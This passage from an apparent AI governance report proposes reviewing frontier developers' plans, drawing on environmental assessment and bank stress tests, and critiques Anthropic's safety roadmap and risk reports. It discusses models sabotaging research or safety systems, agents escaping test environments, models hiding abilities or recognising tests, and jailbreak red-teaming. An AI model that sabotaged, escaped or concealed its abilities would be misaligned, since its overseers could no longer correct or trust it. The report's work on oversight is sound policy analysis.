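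Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*, a Turkish news report. That is about $317 million at the exchange rate implied by the article's revenue figures, so Z.ai would have to spend more than twice as much in the second half to reach the proposed line of $1 billion. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reports the company's claim that its GLM-5.3 model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding security weaknesses in source code. The model lagged on the harder work of exploiting them. This is the company's own claim about a narrow set of tests, but it suggests that a developer below the proposed line can come close to the leaders in a dangerous field. A $500 million line would include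 Z.ai if its spending continued at the same rate, but it would still miss any developer that achieved similar results with less money.

Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede this objection. They write that regulating the largest developers may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers, but maintain that it would still be necessary because the most advanced systems will pose risks that others do not. They have no very good answer for the remaining developers, though they suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They also mention a trigger that applies when a company passes either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. Legislators could use it to close part of the gap, but some developers would stay below both thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold, such as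 fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing components from existing ones. Adding a trigger based on tested capabilities would cover some of these models, but only after they had been built.

The other objection is that a company could divide its research spending among several legal entities so that none reaches the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks. Banking regulators, for instance, look at which companies are under common control, and labour law can treat connected businesses as a single employer. An attempt to split up a frontier company would also be easy to notice because there are so few of them. This answers the objection fairly well, but a developer could still label research spending as product development without creating a new company. Compute thresholds are no better protected against misreporting. *Hardware-Level Governance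 of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

### A rule for sorting risks

Four questions help to decide where a particular risk belongs.

1. Do several models share it?
2. Does it build up through changes that each look too small to review?
3. When does it become costly to reverse?
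4. Must the model exist before anyone can assess it?

If the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes, reviewers should examine the risk across the whole developer. If the answer to question 4 is yes, they also need to test the model. The answer to question 3 determines when the review must happen. If a risk becomes hard to reverse before anyone has built the model, reviewers should address it in the plan review. If it becomes hard to reverse during internal use, testing the model just before release is too late.

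The table applies these questions to six risks. Internal sabotage here includes damage to safety systems as well as research. Concentration of computing power means that one company or a few people in it control so much hardware that others can no longer compete with them or hold them to account.

| Risk | Shared by several models? | Builds up through small changes? | When it becomes costly to reverse | Must the model exist first? | Where to review it |
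|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Yes, the same systems often protect them all | Yes, as more staff and agents get access | When someone copies the weights | No for the defences; yes for how harmful a theft would be | Plan, developer-wide and model |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes, as agents take over more tasks | When later models depend on the agents' work | No for the company's intentions; yes for the model's abilities | Plan, developer-wide and model |
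| Internal sabotage | Yes | Yes, through small edits and wider permissions | When tampered data or code enters later models | No for employees; yes for a model's behaviour | Developer-wide and model |
| Biological misuse | Partly, through shared training data | Sometimes, through new tools and fine-tuning | When the weights are public, or a user has the information | Yes, apart from choices about data | Mainly model; plan and developer-wide for data and combinations |
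| Jailbreak resistance | Partly, since one jailbreak may work on many models | Yes, as filters and instructions change | When the weights are public; otherwise usually fixable | Yes | Model, with new tests after changes |
| Concentration of computing power | Yes | Yes, through successive purchases | When the company signs long contracts and builds data centres | No | Plan, with developer-wide checks |

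Whether a risk belongs in the review of the developer or of a model is a judgement, and it can change with the developer's circumstances. For example, if a company keeps its strongest model on a separate, isolated network, that model's own review should cover part of the risk of its theft.

Jailbreak resistance can stay in the model review because reviewers can measure it only on a particular model with its filters in place. But models share weaknesses, and the California report cites research in which jailbreaks for one language model also worked on many others. Whoever finds a jailbreak should therefore tell the teams responsible for the company's other models so they can retest them.

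Reviewers have to assess the concentration of computing power by examining the developer, because testing a model doesn't show how much hardware its developer will own in three years. They would ask what share of the available chips the company plans to control, who inside it decides how to use them, and who could overrule those people. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine how much hardware a company has and how the company allocates it. But they do not design their audits around AI's wider effects on the economy and society, so a plan review would have to add the question of concentration.

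### Risks that need both kinds of review

Weight theft, automated AI research, internal sabotage and biological misuse each need a review of the developer as well as tests of the model.

For weight theft, reviewers of the plan should ask whether security will improve before the company trains models that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. Reviewers of the developer as a whole check which people and agents can currently reach the weights, and whether the company would notice someone copying them. Reviewers of an individual model should establish how much damage a thief could do with it, which determines how strong the company's defences need to be. They have to do this before the company stores the finished weights on its ordinary systems. If the model needs stronger protection than the company has, it isn't safe to keep there, even if it does well in every other test.

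A plan for automated AI research should state how much of the work the company intends to give to agents, and how much of their output people will still check. Reviewers of the whole developer can compare this with what happens in practice. They might find that engineers now approve the agents' code without reading it, although nobody decided that they should. Before the company uses a new model for this work, that model's reviewers should ask which research tasks it can complete alone and whether it reports its failures honestly.

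Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility of a company using a misaligned model to build new models or monitor its own security. To assess the risk of sabotage across the developer, reviewers should check whether a single employee or agent can alter training data, code or safety tests without a second person's approval, and whether the logs would show who did it. Those reviewing the model should give it realistic opportunities to tamper with such work and see whether it does. The model's permissions should depend on both findings, since a small tendency to tamper is much more dangerous where nobody checks the changes.

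Reviewers should do most of their work on biological misuse at the level of the individual model. They have to find out whether the model, with its safeguards, gives a novice meaningful help, and whether a determined user can get around those safeguards. Earlier, when they review the developer's plan, they should ask which dangerous material the company will leave out of its training data. When they review the developer as a whole, they should ask whether an older, internal or specially fine-tuned model could supply the knowledge that the new one lacks, and who has access to both.

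## Reviewing a multi-year plan

Environmental assessment, like AI review, began with individual projects, and US agencies mostly studied one at a time after the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect in 1970. Many governments later extended the method to plans, because reviewing a single road comes too late to decide whether the region needs a road at all. Their experience shows how to organise a plan review and where such reviews tend to fail.

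### Environmental assessment of plans

The European Union has separate laws for plans and projects. A company that wants to build a wind farm often has to assess the effects of that wind farm. The European Union's *Directive 2001/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) covers earlier decisions, such as a county's plan for where wind farms may go. It applies to plans that public authorities prepare in fields such as energy, transport and land use, and that set the terms on which they will later permit projects. Specialists call this kind of review strategic environmental assessment. It has seven steps:

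1. Screening: the authority decides whether the plan needs an assessment. Small local plans and minor changes need one only if they are likely to have significant effects. An authority that decides against an assessment must publish its reasons.
2. Scoping: the authority consults environmental agencies on what to study and in how much detail. It can leave a question to a later stage if people can answer it better there.
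3. Alternatives: the report evaluates the likely effects of the plan and of reasonable alternatives that serve its objectives.
4. Cumulative effects: the report covers the combined effects of many projects, each of which might look harmless alone.
5. Consultation: the authority publishes the draft plan with the report, and gives environmental agencies and the public time to comment before it adopts anything.
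6. Decision: the authority takes the report and the comments into account. It then publishes a statement on how it did so and why it preferred this plan to the alternatives.
7. Monitoring: the authority watches for unforeseen harm early enough to correct it.

The directive regulates the procedure but leaves the decision to the authority, which can adopt the plan even after a damning report. But the authority has to explain its choice in writing, which probably makes a better alternative harder to ignore.

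The directive does not cover some of the most important decisions. It exempts budgets, financial plans and plans that serve only national defence. *Tiering of Environmental Assessment* (González Del Campo, Thérivel and Malepe, 2021) reports that in 2020 an Irish court held that the government's National Development Plan needed no assessment, partly because it did not set rules for approving particular projects. The paper also quotes a local planner who asked why anyone should bother to assess local plans when national policies are exempt. An AI developer could exploit a similar gap by calling its most important decision a vision or a budget. Whoever sets up a plan review should therefore define the plan by what it commits the company to, whatever the document is called.

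### Passing conclusions from plans to projects

A plan review saves work later only if project reviewers use its conclusions. Tiering is meant to make this happen by settling broad questions in the plan review, so that later reviews handle only what is specific to each project. For example, if a region has already decided that it needs a new road, the road's reviewers can concentrate on its route and design.

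American agencies tier their environmental reviews too. A programmatic review covers a whole program or policy, and reviews of individual projects refer back to it. A federal regulation, of which CustomsMobile keeps a copy, told agencies to concentrate each review on the issues "ripe for decision" and only summarise what the broader review had covered. The White House office that issued the regulation withdrew it in 2025, but Congress had written the practice into the National Environmental Policy Act in 2023. Under that amendment, an agency may rely on a programmatic review for five years without re-examining it, unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. After five years, it must first check that the analysis and its assumptions still hold.

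In practice, reviewers pass on conclusions less often than these rules suggest. Therivel and González Del Campo (2021), in *Ripe for decision*, reviewed the international literature, interviewed 14 experts and concluded that tiering happens only sporadically. The Irish study by González Del Campo and colleagues compared 9 plan assessments with 12 assessments of related projects. The plan assessments influenced the alternatives considered in 9 of the 12 projects, but the measures to reduce harm in only 4, the choice of topics to study in 2, and monitoring in another 2. The researchers had looked for cases of good practice, so ordinary plan assessments probably have less influence.

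The plan assessments worked best where they settled a concrete question early. In Cherrywood, a new district of Dublin, the masterplan fixed the location, size and scale of the town centre, so the project's assessors did not have to compare sites again. Waterford's city plan set energy standards for all new council housing and required other new council buildings to be carbon neutral after 2014. Introducing such rules one building at a time would have been harder.

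Other assessments were too vague to help. In Waterford, assessors marked some effects as "uncertain" and left them to the project reviews. This was partly sensible, since nobody can measure a building's effects before it has been designed. But some assessments also listed protective measures that the law already required, which gave later reviewers nothing new. Only one of the nine assessments connected its monitoring to specific projects. Plan review should be especially good at assessing cumulative effects, but González Del Campo and colleagues quote Gunn and Noble's 2011 conclusion that the method has largely failed at this.

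Timing also caused problems, because projects may start before the plan that should guide them, or so long afterwards that the plan's assessment is out of date. Only one of three wind farms in County Clare adopted the protective measures in the county's wind strategy, but this is weak evidence that the builders of the other two ignored the plan. The researchers date the wind farms to 2012 and 2014 and the strategy to 2017–2023, so the builders may have had only an earlier version to follow.

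*Guidance on Strategic Environmental Assessment–Environmental Impact Assessment Tiering* (Thérivel and González Del Campo, 2021) recommends an explicit hand-over. The people assessing a plan should state what later reviewers need to know, and those reviewers should record that they have received it. The later reviewers must also be willing to treat the earlier decision as binding. The guidance identifies "silo assessment", lack of training and restrictive legal requirements as institutional obstacles.

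An AI developer could make the hand-over from plan review to model review quite simple. Suppose a plan review concludes that the company may keep models below a certain level of cyber capability on its ordinary servers. The reviewers record this conclusion, the tests that define the level and the date the conclusion expires. When a new model arrives, its reviewers check whether it falls below the level. If it does, they don't need to examine the servers again. Otherwise, the company can't rely on the earlier conclusion to store the model there. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly allows for a developer to provide a single analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release.

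### Capital plans at large banks

Strategic environmental assessment mainly applies to public authorities, which can publish their draft plans. Banking offers a closer precedent for reviewing a private company's confidential plans. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve began requiring the largest banks to submit a capital plan every year. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Each bank projects its income, losses and capital over at least nine quarters, both in expected conditions and in a severe recession, and states how much it intends to pay its shareholders. The Federal Reserve also makes projections with its own models, so a bank can't pass just by choosing optimistic assumptions.

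The supervisor has also judged the quality of the planning. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan, although the bank would have had enough capital in the severe scenario. It objected that Citigroup could not reliably project revenue and losses for important parts of its global business. As a result, the bank could not increase its payments to shareholders as planned. In 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced its yearly pass-or-fail decision on each bank's projected capital with a capital buffer based on the bank's projected losses.

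Reviewers of an AI developer could use adverse scenarios in much the same way. They might ask what the company would do if its models reached a dangerous level of ability a year early, or if a security project took twice as long as expected. They should also make their own estimates of when the models will reach that level and when the project will be finished. The bank lost its planned payments, which is also a precedent for letting a developer's board block a training run when a review goes badly.

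A bank supervisor can express the result of a stress test as a ratio of capital to assets and check its models against past recessions. Nobody has an equivalent ratio for the risk that AI agents will sabotage research, and there are few past cases from which to estimate one. A stress test of an AI plan therefore can't provide a reliable pass mark, though it can still show that two dates in the plan conflict.

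### A procedure for an AI developer

The reviewers first obtain the plan, which they may have to assemble from board papers, budgets, contracts for chips and data centres, the research leads' priorities and the security team's schedule. They should give contracts and budgets more weight than presentations. If executives say that agents will do only a small part of the research, but the budget reserves most of the computing power for those agents, the budget is probably the better guide.

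The company can screen later changes to avoid repeating the whole review each time. It might require a full review when it adds more than a quarter to its planned computing power, gives agents a new kind of work or decides to build a capability that the last review did not consider. Moving a product launch by a month would not need one. Whoever decides against a review should write down the reasons, as under the European directive.

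The reviewers next extract the plan's assumptions. For every capability that matters to safety, they record when the company expects to develop it, how much computing power the company assumes, and what the company intends to do with the capability. They also ask for an early date, by which the company thinks there is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that the capability will exist. Safeguards have to be ready by the early date, because a company that prepares only for the expected date will be late about half the time even if its forecasts are good.

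The company should then describe alternatives that its executives could really choose, because an option nobody would choose only makes the preferred plan look better. For example, it could automate research more slowly, let agents work in only some fields, or use the same computing power to serve customers. For each alternative, the reviewers compare the benefits, the risks and how hard it would be to change course later. Before executives approve the plan, the reviewers should consult the security and alignment teams and the outside testers who will examine the resulting models.

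They can now compare how long each safeguard takes with the date on which the company needs it. Let *E* be the early date for the capability, *L* the time needed to build the safeguard and *M* a margin for delays. The company must start work by

latest start = *E* − *L* − *M*.

For example, if a capability might arrive in December 2027, and the safeguard needs 12 months plus a 3-month margin, work has to start by September 2026. If that date has already passed, the company should choose openly between adding people, using a weaker temporary protection on a narrower range of work, and postponing the capability. A list of planned safeguards can look reassuring even when several cannot be ready in time.

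A company that skips this calculation may end up changing a safety standard just as it starts to apply. In October 2024, Anthropic described its planned "ASL-3" safeguards for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the security standard covered and called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it released its first model under ASL-3. The narrower scope may have been reasonable, but outsiders had hardly any time to discuss it before the release.

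Reviewers should also decide in advance what would reopen the plan. Conditions might include a capability arriving a quarter earlier than expected, a safeguard being delayed past the last date it would be useful, or an agent escaping its test environment. The review also needs an expiry date. Five years, the period in NEPA, would be far too long, because five years before October 2026 OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. Six months seems a reasonable maximum for capability forecasts, but the company could keep its conclusions about buildings or long contracts for longer if nothing relevant changes.

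When the review ends, the executives publish or circulate a statement of what the review changed, why they chose this plan over the alternatives, and which conclusions later reviewers may rely on. If the statement lists no changes, the board should ask whether the executives had chosen the plan before the review began.

### OpenAI's March 2028 target

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Reviewers could learn a lot from this date alone.

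Reviewers would first need OpenAI to say what it means by an automated researcher. It could mean a system that carries out experiments designed by people, or one that decides what to study, runs thousands of experiments in parallel and builds the next model. Mistakes or sabotage would be much harder to notice in the second case. Reviewers would also need to know how many copies OpenAI plans to run, how much computing power the copies will have and what they can change without a person's approval.

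The safeguards have to be ready before the target date of March 2028, because agents will probably take over OpenAI's research gradually. A flaw that one of them puts into the training code in 2027 could affect every later model. OpenAI might also succeed early, so the reviewers could reasonably plan for September 2027 as well as March 2028.

They then need estimates of how long the safeguards take. OpenAI's engineers could supply these, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) offers rough public figures. Anthropic gave itself a little over ten months from February 2026 to create central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for trouble. It allowed about sixteen months for a broad programme to strengthen its internal systems against theft and tampering. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, so two years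 is a reasonable first guess. The table applies these durations to OpenAI, with no margin for delay.

| Safeguard | Assumed time to build | Latest start for September 2027 | Latest start for March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central records of AI development, with automated analysis | 10 months | November 2026 | May 2027 |
| Broad strengthening of internal security | 16 months | May 2026 | November 2026 |
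| Isolated networks for the most sensitive work | 24 months | September 2025 | March 2026 |

By October 2026, the latest start for isolated networks had passed in both cases. OpenAI could still complete the broader security work for March 2028 if it started within weeks. OpenAI may not be late, since it may have begun all three projects long ago and announced tighter network controls after the Hugging Face attack. Given these dates, reviewers would first ask when each project began, how many people are working on it and what evidence there is that it will finish in time. If OpenAI had not begun work on isolation, its executives would have to explain why the researcher could operate safely without it, or move the target.

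Even these dates are probably too optimistic. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of its own work on isolated networks in 43 days, from 2 April to 15 May 2026. It took 181 days, until 30 September, because the company moved people to other security work. The reviewers should ask OpenAI how often its previous security projects finished on time and choose the margin *M* accordingly.

Alternatives to the plan deserve as much attention as its dates. OpenAI could keep the March 2028 target but require a person to approve every change that agents make to training code. It could automate safety testing first, or let the automated researcher work only on small models until the people supervising it understand its behaviour better. It could replace the date with a condition, and give the researcher more freedom only after the records and security measures are working. The last option is the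 safest, though it would make the target less useful for deciding when to buy chips and hire staff.

Reviewers could use an adverse scenario to test how far the company could still reverse its plan. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Suppose agents are doing most of the research by late 2027 and one of them reaches an outside company's systems. OpenAI might need to stop the agents, but the researchers who used to do their work may have moved to other jobs by then, and a pause would halt almost everything. The reviewers could ask the company to keep enough people in practice to run essential work without agents, and to rehearse a pause every few months.

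Finally, the reviewers would agree with OpenAI on when to reopen the plan. Suitable events include agents completing week-long research tasks three months ahead of schedule, a serious security incident, or engineers approving most of the agents' code without reading it. They should also reopen it if a new data-centre contract provides computing power that they did not originally assume.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

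Anthropic's roadmap of non-binding safety goals is the closest existing document to a public plan of this kind. The company hopes the goals will help departments cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. Under its policy, Anthropic must discuss missed goals and changes to the roadmap in its periodic Risk Reports.

The May 2026 copy of the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* contained seven goals. Anthropic had removed four of them by 19 October, according to its *Previous goals* (2026) and the current roadmap.

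| Goal in May 2026 | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Propose policies for managing AI risks worldwide | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Complete experimental security projects | September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Check that models follow Anthropic's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with some parts completed |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
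| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Record and monitor internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Make a broad set of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with additions for data centres and platforms |

Anthropic also added two policy goals: a proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026 and a framework for governing the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

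The jailbreak goal was the best test of Anthropic's ability to meet a target. In February the company said it would build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It then compared its automated system with the bounty entries on eight questions and three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. The result is impressive, and Anthropic had set the standard beforehand, but the company ran and judged the comparison itself. The goal also mentioned chemical weapons, which the reported comparison did not cover.

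The security projects are harder to grade. Anthropic built prototypes of isolated working environments and a system for checking that outputs come from a particular set of model weights. The original goal for the isolated environments also included physical security controls, which the company did not focus on. "Broadly achieved" seems fair for the prototypes but rather generous for the goal as a whole. The experiment finished late but was still useful, because Anthropic had been sceptical about isolated networks in May and by October planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future.

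The alignment goal fared worst. Anthropic had promised to thoroughly red-team, or attack, its own arguments that its models were safe, but reported doing so less extensively than intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against its principles, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to drop one check, but the company retired the whole goal 18 days after its target date without setting a new one, and the October roadmap had no dated alignment goal.

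Small changes in wording can matter too. Anthropic first promised to update its public principles within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it revised this so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the change could give it much more time. Outsiders can notice the change only because Anthropic keeps the old wording in its archive, which is a strength of the roadmap.

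GovAI found the roadmap valuable for similar reasons. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised strong protections for future models but did not define them in detail or explain how it would achieve them. The roadmap's concrete, near-term goals make it easier to judge whether the plans are realistic. GovAI's researchers hope that other developers will publish something similar. But they criticise the arrangement because Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public version. They suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for the goals. This would let outsiders tell whether the company had moved people between safety projects, as it did in May, or away from safety altogether.

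Zvi Mowshowitz is more sceptical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he doubts that anything in the roadmap will constrain the company in important ways. He does not object in principle to a policy that combines goals with firm commitments, but he thinks that what Anthropic calls commitments do not really bind it either. In another copy of the post, he calls the contents mostly very high-level, with some good details. That description is too harsh on the jailbreak goal, which was specific enough to fail. It fits the broad security goal better, since Anthropic promises to achieve "a strong majority" of a list that outsiders cannot fully see.

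The roadmap's main limitation is that it lets readers review Anthropic's plans for safety work but not its plans for developing more capable models. It gives no computing budget for future models and no slower alternatives that the company has considered. Anthropic does forecast that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its own decisions about training and computing power will help determine whether that happens. The forecast's wording was the same in May and October.

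A reviewer of the full plan would notice that the broad security work is targeted for 1 July 2027, several months after automated research might arrive. Anthropic expects to complete most of its goals by then, but its examples do not include the security work. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly strong enough to resist theft by foreign states for models at this level, but says it cannot commit to this alone. If it clearly leads its competitors, Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it makes no unconditional promise to do so in a close race. The reviewer would therefore ask what Anthropic will do with such a model if it arrives in February 2027 and the security work is unfinished.

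Anthropic's new policy goal on pace is more relevant to this question. The company acknowledges that automated research could make progress faster than governments and safety teams can handle, and that speed itself could become an important risk. But its goal is to offer policymakers options or explain why it decided not to. Anthropic could also use the exercise to examine its own schedule.

### Secrecy and changing plans

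Developers have good reasons to keep their capability plans secret. Competitors could learn from them which methods look promising, and attackers could learn which systems will be weak and for how long. The European approach of publishing the whole draft would therefore be unsuitable, but bank supervision shows that a confidential review is possible. Anthropic already gives the unredacted roadmap to all its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect members of the board. A few carefully chosen reviewers are unlikely to pose a greater risk of leaks than the entire workforce.

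A capability plan is more sensitive than a list of safety goals, so reviewers should receive only what they need. They can usually assess the timing of safeguards from expected capabilities, amounts of computing power, permissions and dates, without learning the training methods. If a method itself creates the risk, for example by making a model's reasoning unreadable, one or two specialists can examine that part on the company's premises. Reviewers who work for several developers could also carry information between them, even unintentionally, so the companies could forbid them from reviewing competitors' plans for a fixed period. The public would receive a summary of the alternatives, the main disagreements and the changes that followed.

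AI plans also change quickly, and capability forecasts are no more stable, so a plan review that depends on one precise forecast will soon be wrong. Anthropic moved the deadline for one security project about a month after setting it, and dropped much of its pessimism about isolated networks within half a year. In October 2024, it admitted that it lacked techniques to confidently predict whether a model would remain safe through the sixfold increase in scale that its policy then used as a safety margin.

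This is a reason to review ranges of dates and update them often. If only one assumption changes, the reviewers can recheck only the safeguards and decisions that depend on it, which might take days. The objection is also weakest for the decisions that most need early review. A company can change a research project in an afternoon, but it cannot quickly move a data centre, replace the network all its researchers use or rehire people whose jobs it has given to agents. If a developer changes even these plans every few weeks, it should delay the commitments that are hard to reverse until its plan is stable enough to review.

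## Periodic risk reports on the whole developer

While a company carries out its plan, someone also has to check every few months how dangerous its current work is. Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most developed public attempt at this, and outsiders have examined several of them closely.

### Coverage and timing

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that staff would not have to work very recent changes into a report at short notice. Staff may add information from after that date, but the company does not promise that this later information is complete.

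A risk report covers every model that the public can use on the coverage date, and any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously. It covers other internal models only if Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, that they could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. For this comparison, Anthropic considers only risks from automated research and from high-stakes misalignment, in which a model with access to sensitive systems sabotages them and makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The rule does not mention internal models that are dangerous because of their capabilities in biology. That omission is reasonable if only a few vetted employees can use those models, but less so if many contractors can.

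Each report must also describe how safeguards have changed since the last report and which goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap the company missed. If Anthropic started using an in-scope model internally between two reports, and the new report would not otherwise review that choice, it must explain how the company made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Without this rule, a model could go unreviewed because staff stopped using it before the next coverage date.

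The timing of Risk Reports does not depend on model releases. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a risk analysis of a single model, called an off-cycle update, when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose severe risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or automation risks than the models already analysed.

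Without off-cycle updates, staff could use a riskier model for about seven months before a periodic report covers it. This would happen if they started using it the day after a report's coverage date, and Anthropic published that report 30 days later and the next one six months after that. The off-cycle rule should shorten this delay considerably. But the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the risk is greater, which may be well after staff get access, and the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. Anyone checking whether the company kept its promise should ask both when staff got access and when Anthropic made the determination.

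### Approval and outside review

Anthropic's own experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then judge whether the assessment is adequate and make the resulting decisions about development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. This exception is sensible because, in a close race, that argument could justify almost any decision to go ahead.

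At least 200 employees receive the full report, and the rest of the regular staff receive a lightly redacted one. Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions would prevent a reader of the public version from judging the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so they normally comment after the executives decide. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

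A model is highly capable in this sense if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. It can do so in two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would otherwise be, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

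Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because it means fitting two years of progress into one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, they achieve a ninefold gain each year. At double the rate, they would achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic revised this definition in version 3.4, a week before the coverage date of its August report. The revision clarified that a constant rate of progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company argues that if other factors keep offsetting the help from AI, the trend may well continue without accelerating. This reading is fair for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it makes the threshold less suitable as a trigger for outside review, because a company could depend on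 AI for most of its research long before its overall pace doubled.

### Reasons for the calendar, and the problem of self-assessment

Anthropic found that frequent reviews can be poor. Its first policy required testing models every three months. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often instead of improving their methods. It finished one round of testing three days late because staff were still trying to draw out the model's full abilities. Anthropic gives a similar reason for separating Risk Reports from releases. The reports should be more thorough than system cards and remain useful for several months, which is easier when a launch doesn't depend on them.

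Risk Reports also partly replace Anthropic's earlier commitment to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. It therefore promises to explain its risks, including any that are significant in absolute terms, and to say why it believes the benefits justify them. Readers now depend much more on the quality of that explanation.

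The main criticism is that Anthropic judges itself. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency, and thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. But its researchers note that the reports still rely largely on the company's own claims, and worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the new policy abandons Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

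Flexibility is a good reason not to fix the tests years in advance, but it doesn't justify letting the executives who want to proceed also decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust could take over that decision without making the tests less flexible.

### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic wrote narrower reports before it wrote one covering the whole company. Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and sent its draft to two groups of reviewers. It wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The table also lists the main assessments since then.

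| Assessment | What it covered | Conclusion on misalignment or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, mostly on evidence up to 20 August 2025 | Very low but not completely negligible risk |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible risk |
| First Risk Report, February 2026 | The company's models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low risk |
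| Separate analysis, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Best-aligned model released so far, though it sometimes took concerning actions |
| Second Risk Report, 14 August 2026 | The company on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low risk |

The August report is the most informative because Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it did so because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also had no plan to release Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, so a system that reviewed only releases might never have covered it.

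In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic begins its case on misalignment by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about would cause little expected harm, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere. It bases this on earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately used adversarial training, and how it trained and tested the current models. Finally, it argues that monitoring, restricted environments and code review would probably prevent most catastrophic harm.

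The risk assessment is weakest on safeguards. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. The low overall rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such misalignment exists. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities could change suddenly with scale, and either would weaken that claim. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may have caught errors of reasoning but is poor evidence about hidden misalignment, since Claude is the kind of system being assessed.

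The August report also revealed a problem that no single release would have exposed. Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It is good that Anthropic reported this, but the gap lasted longer than the maximum interval between two Risk Reports, so regular reporting alone does not guarantee that a company will find such a problem quickly.

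Anthropic's report had a coverage date of 15 July, but the company used later information about its cybersecurity incidents and changed its rating. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, based on Anthropic's answers to earlier questions, says that the first incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A report limited to what Anthropic knew on 15 July would have left the incidents out.

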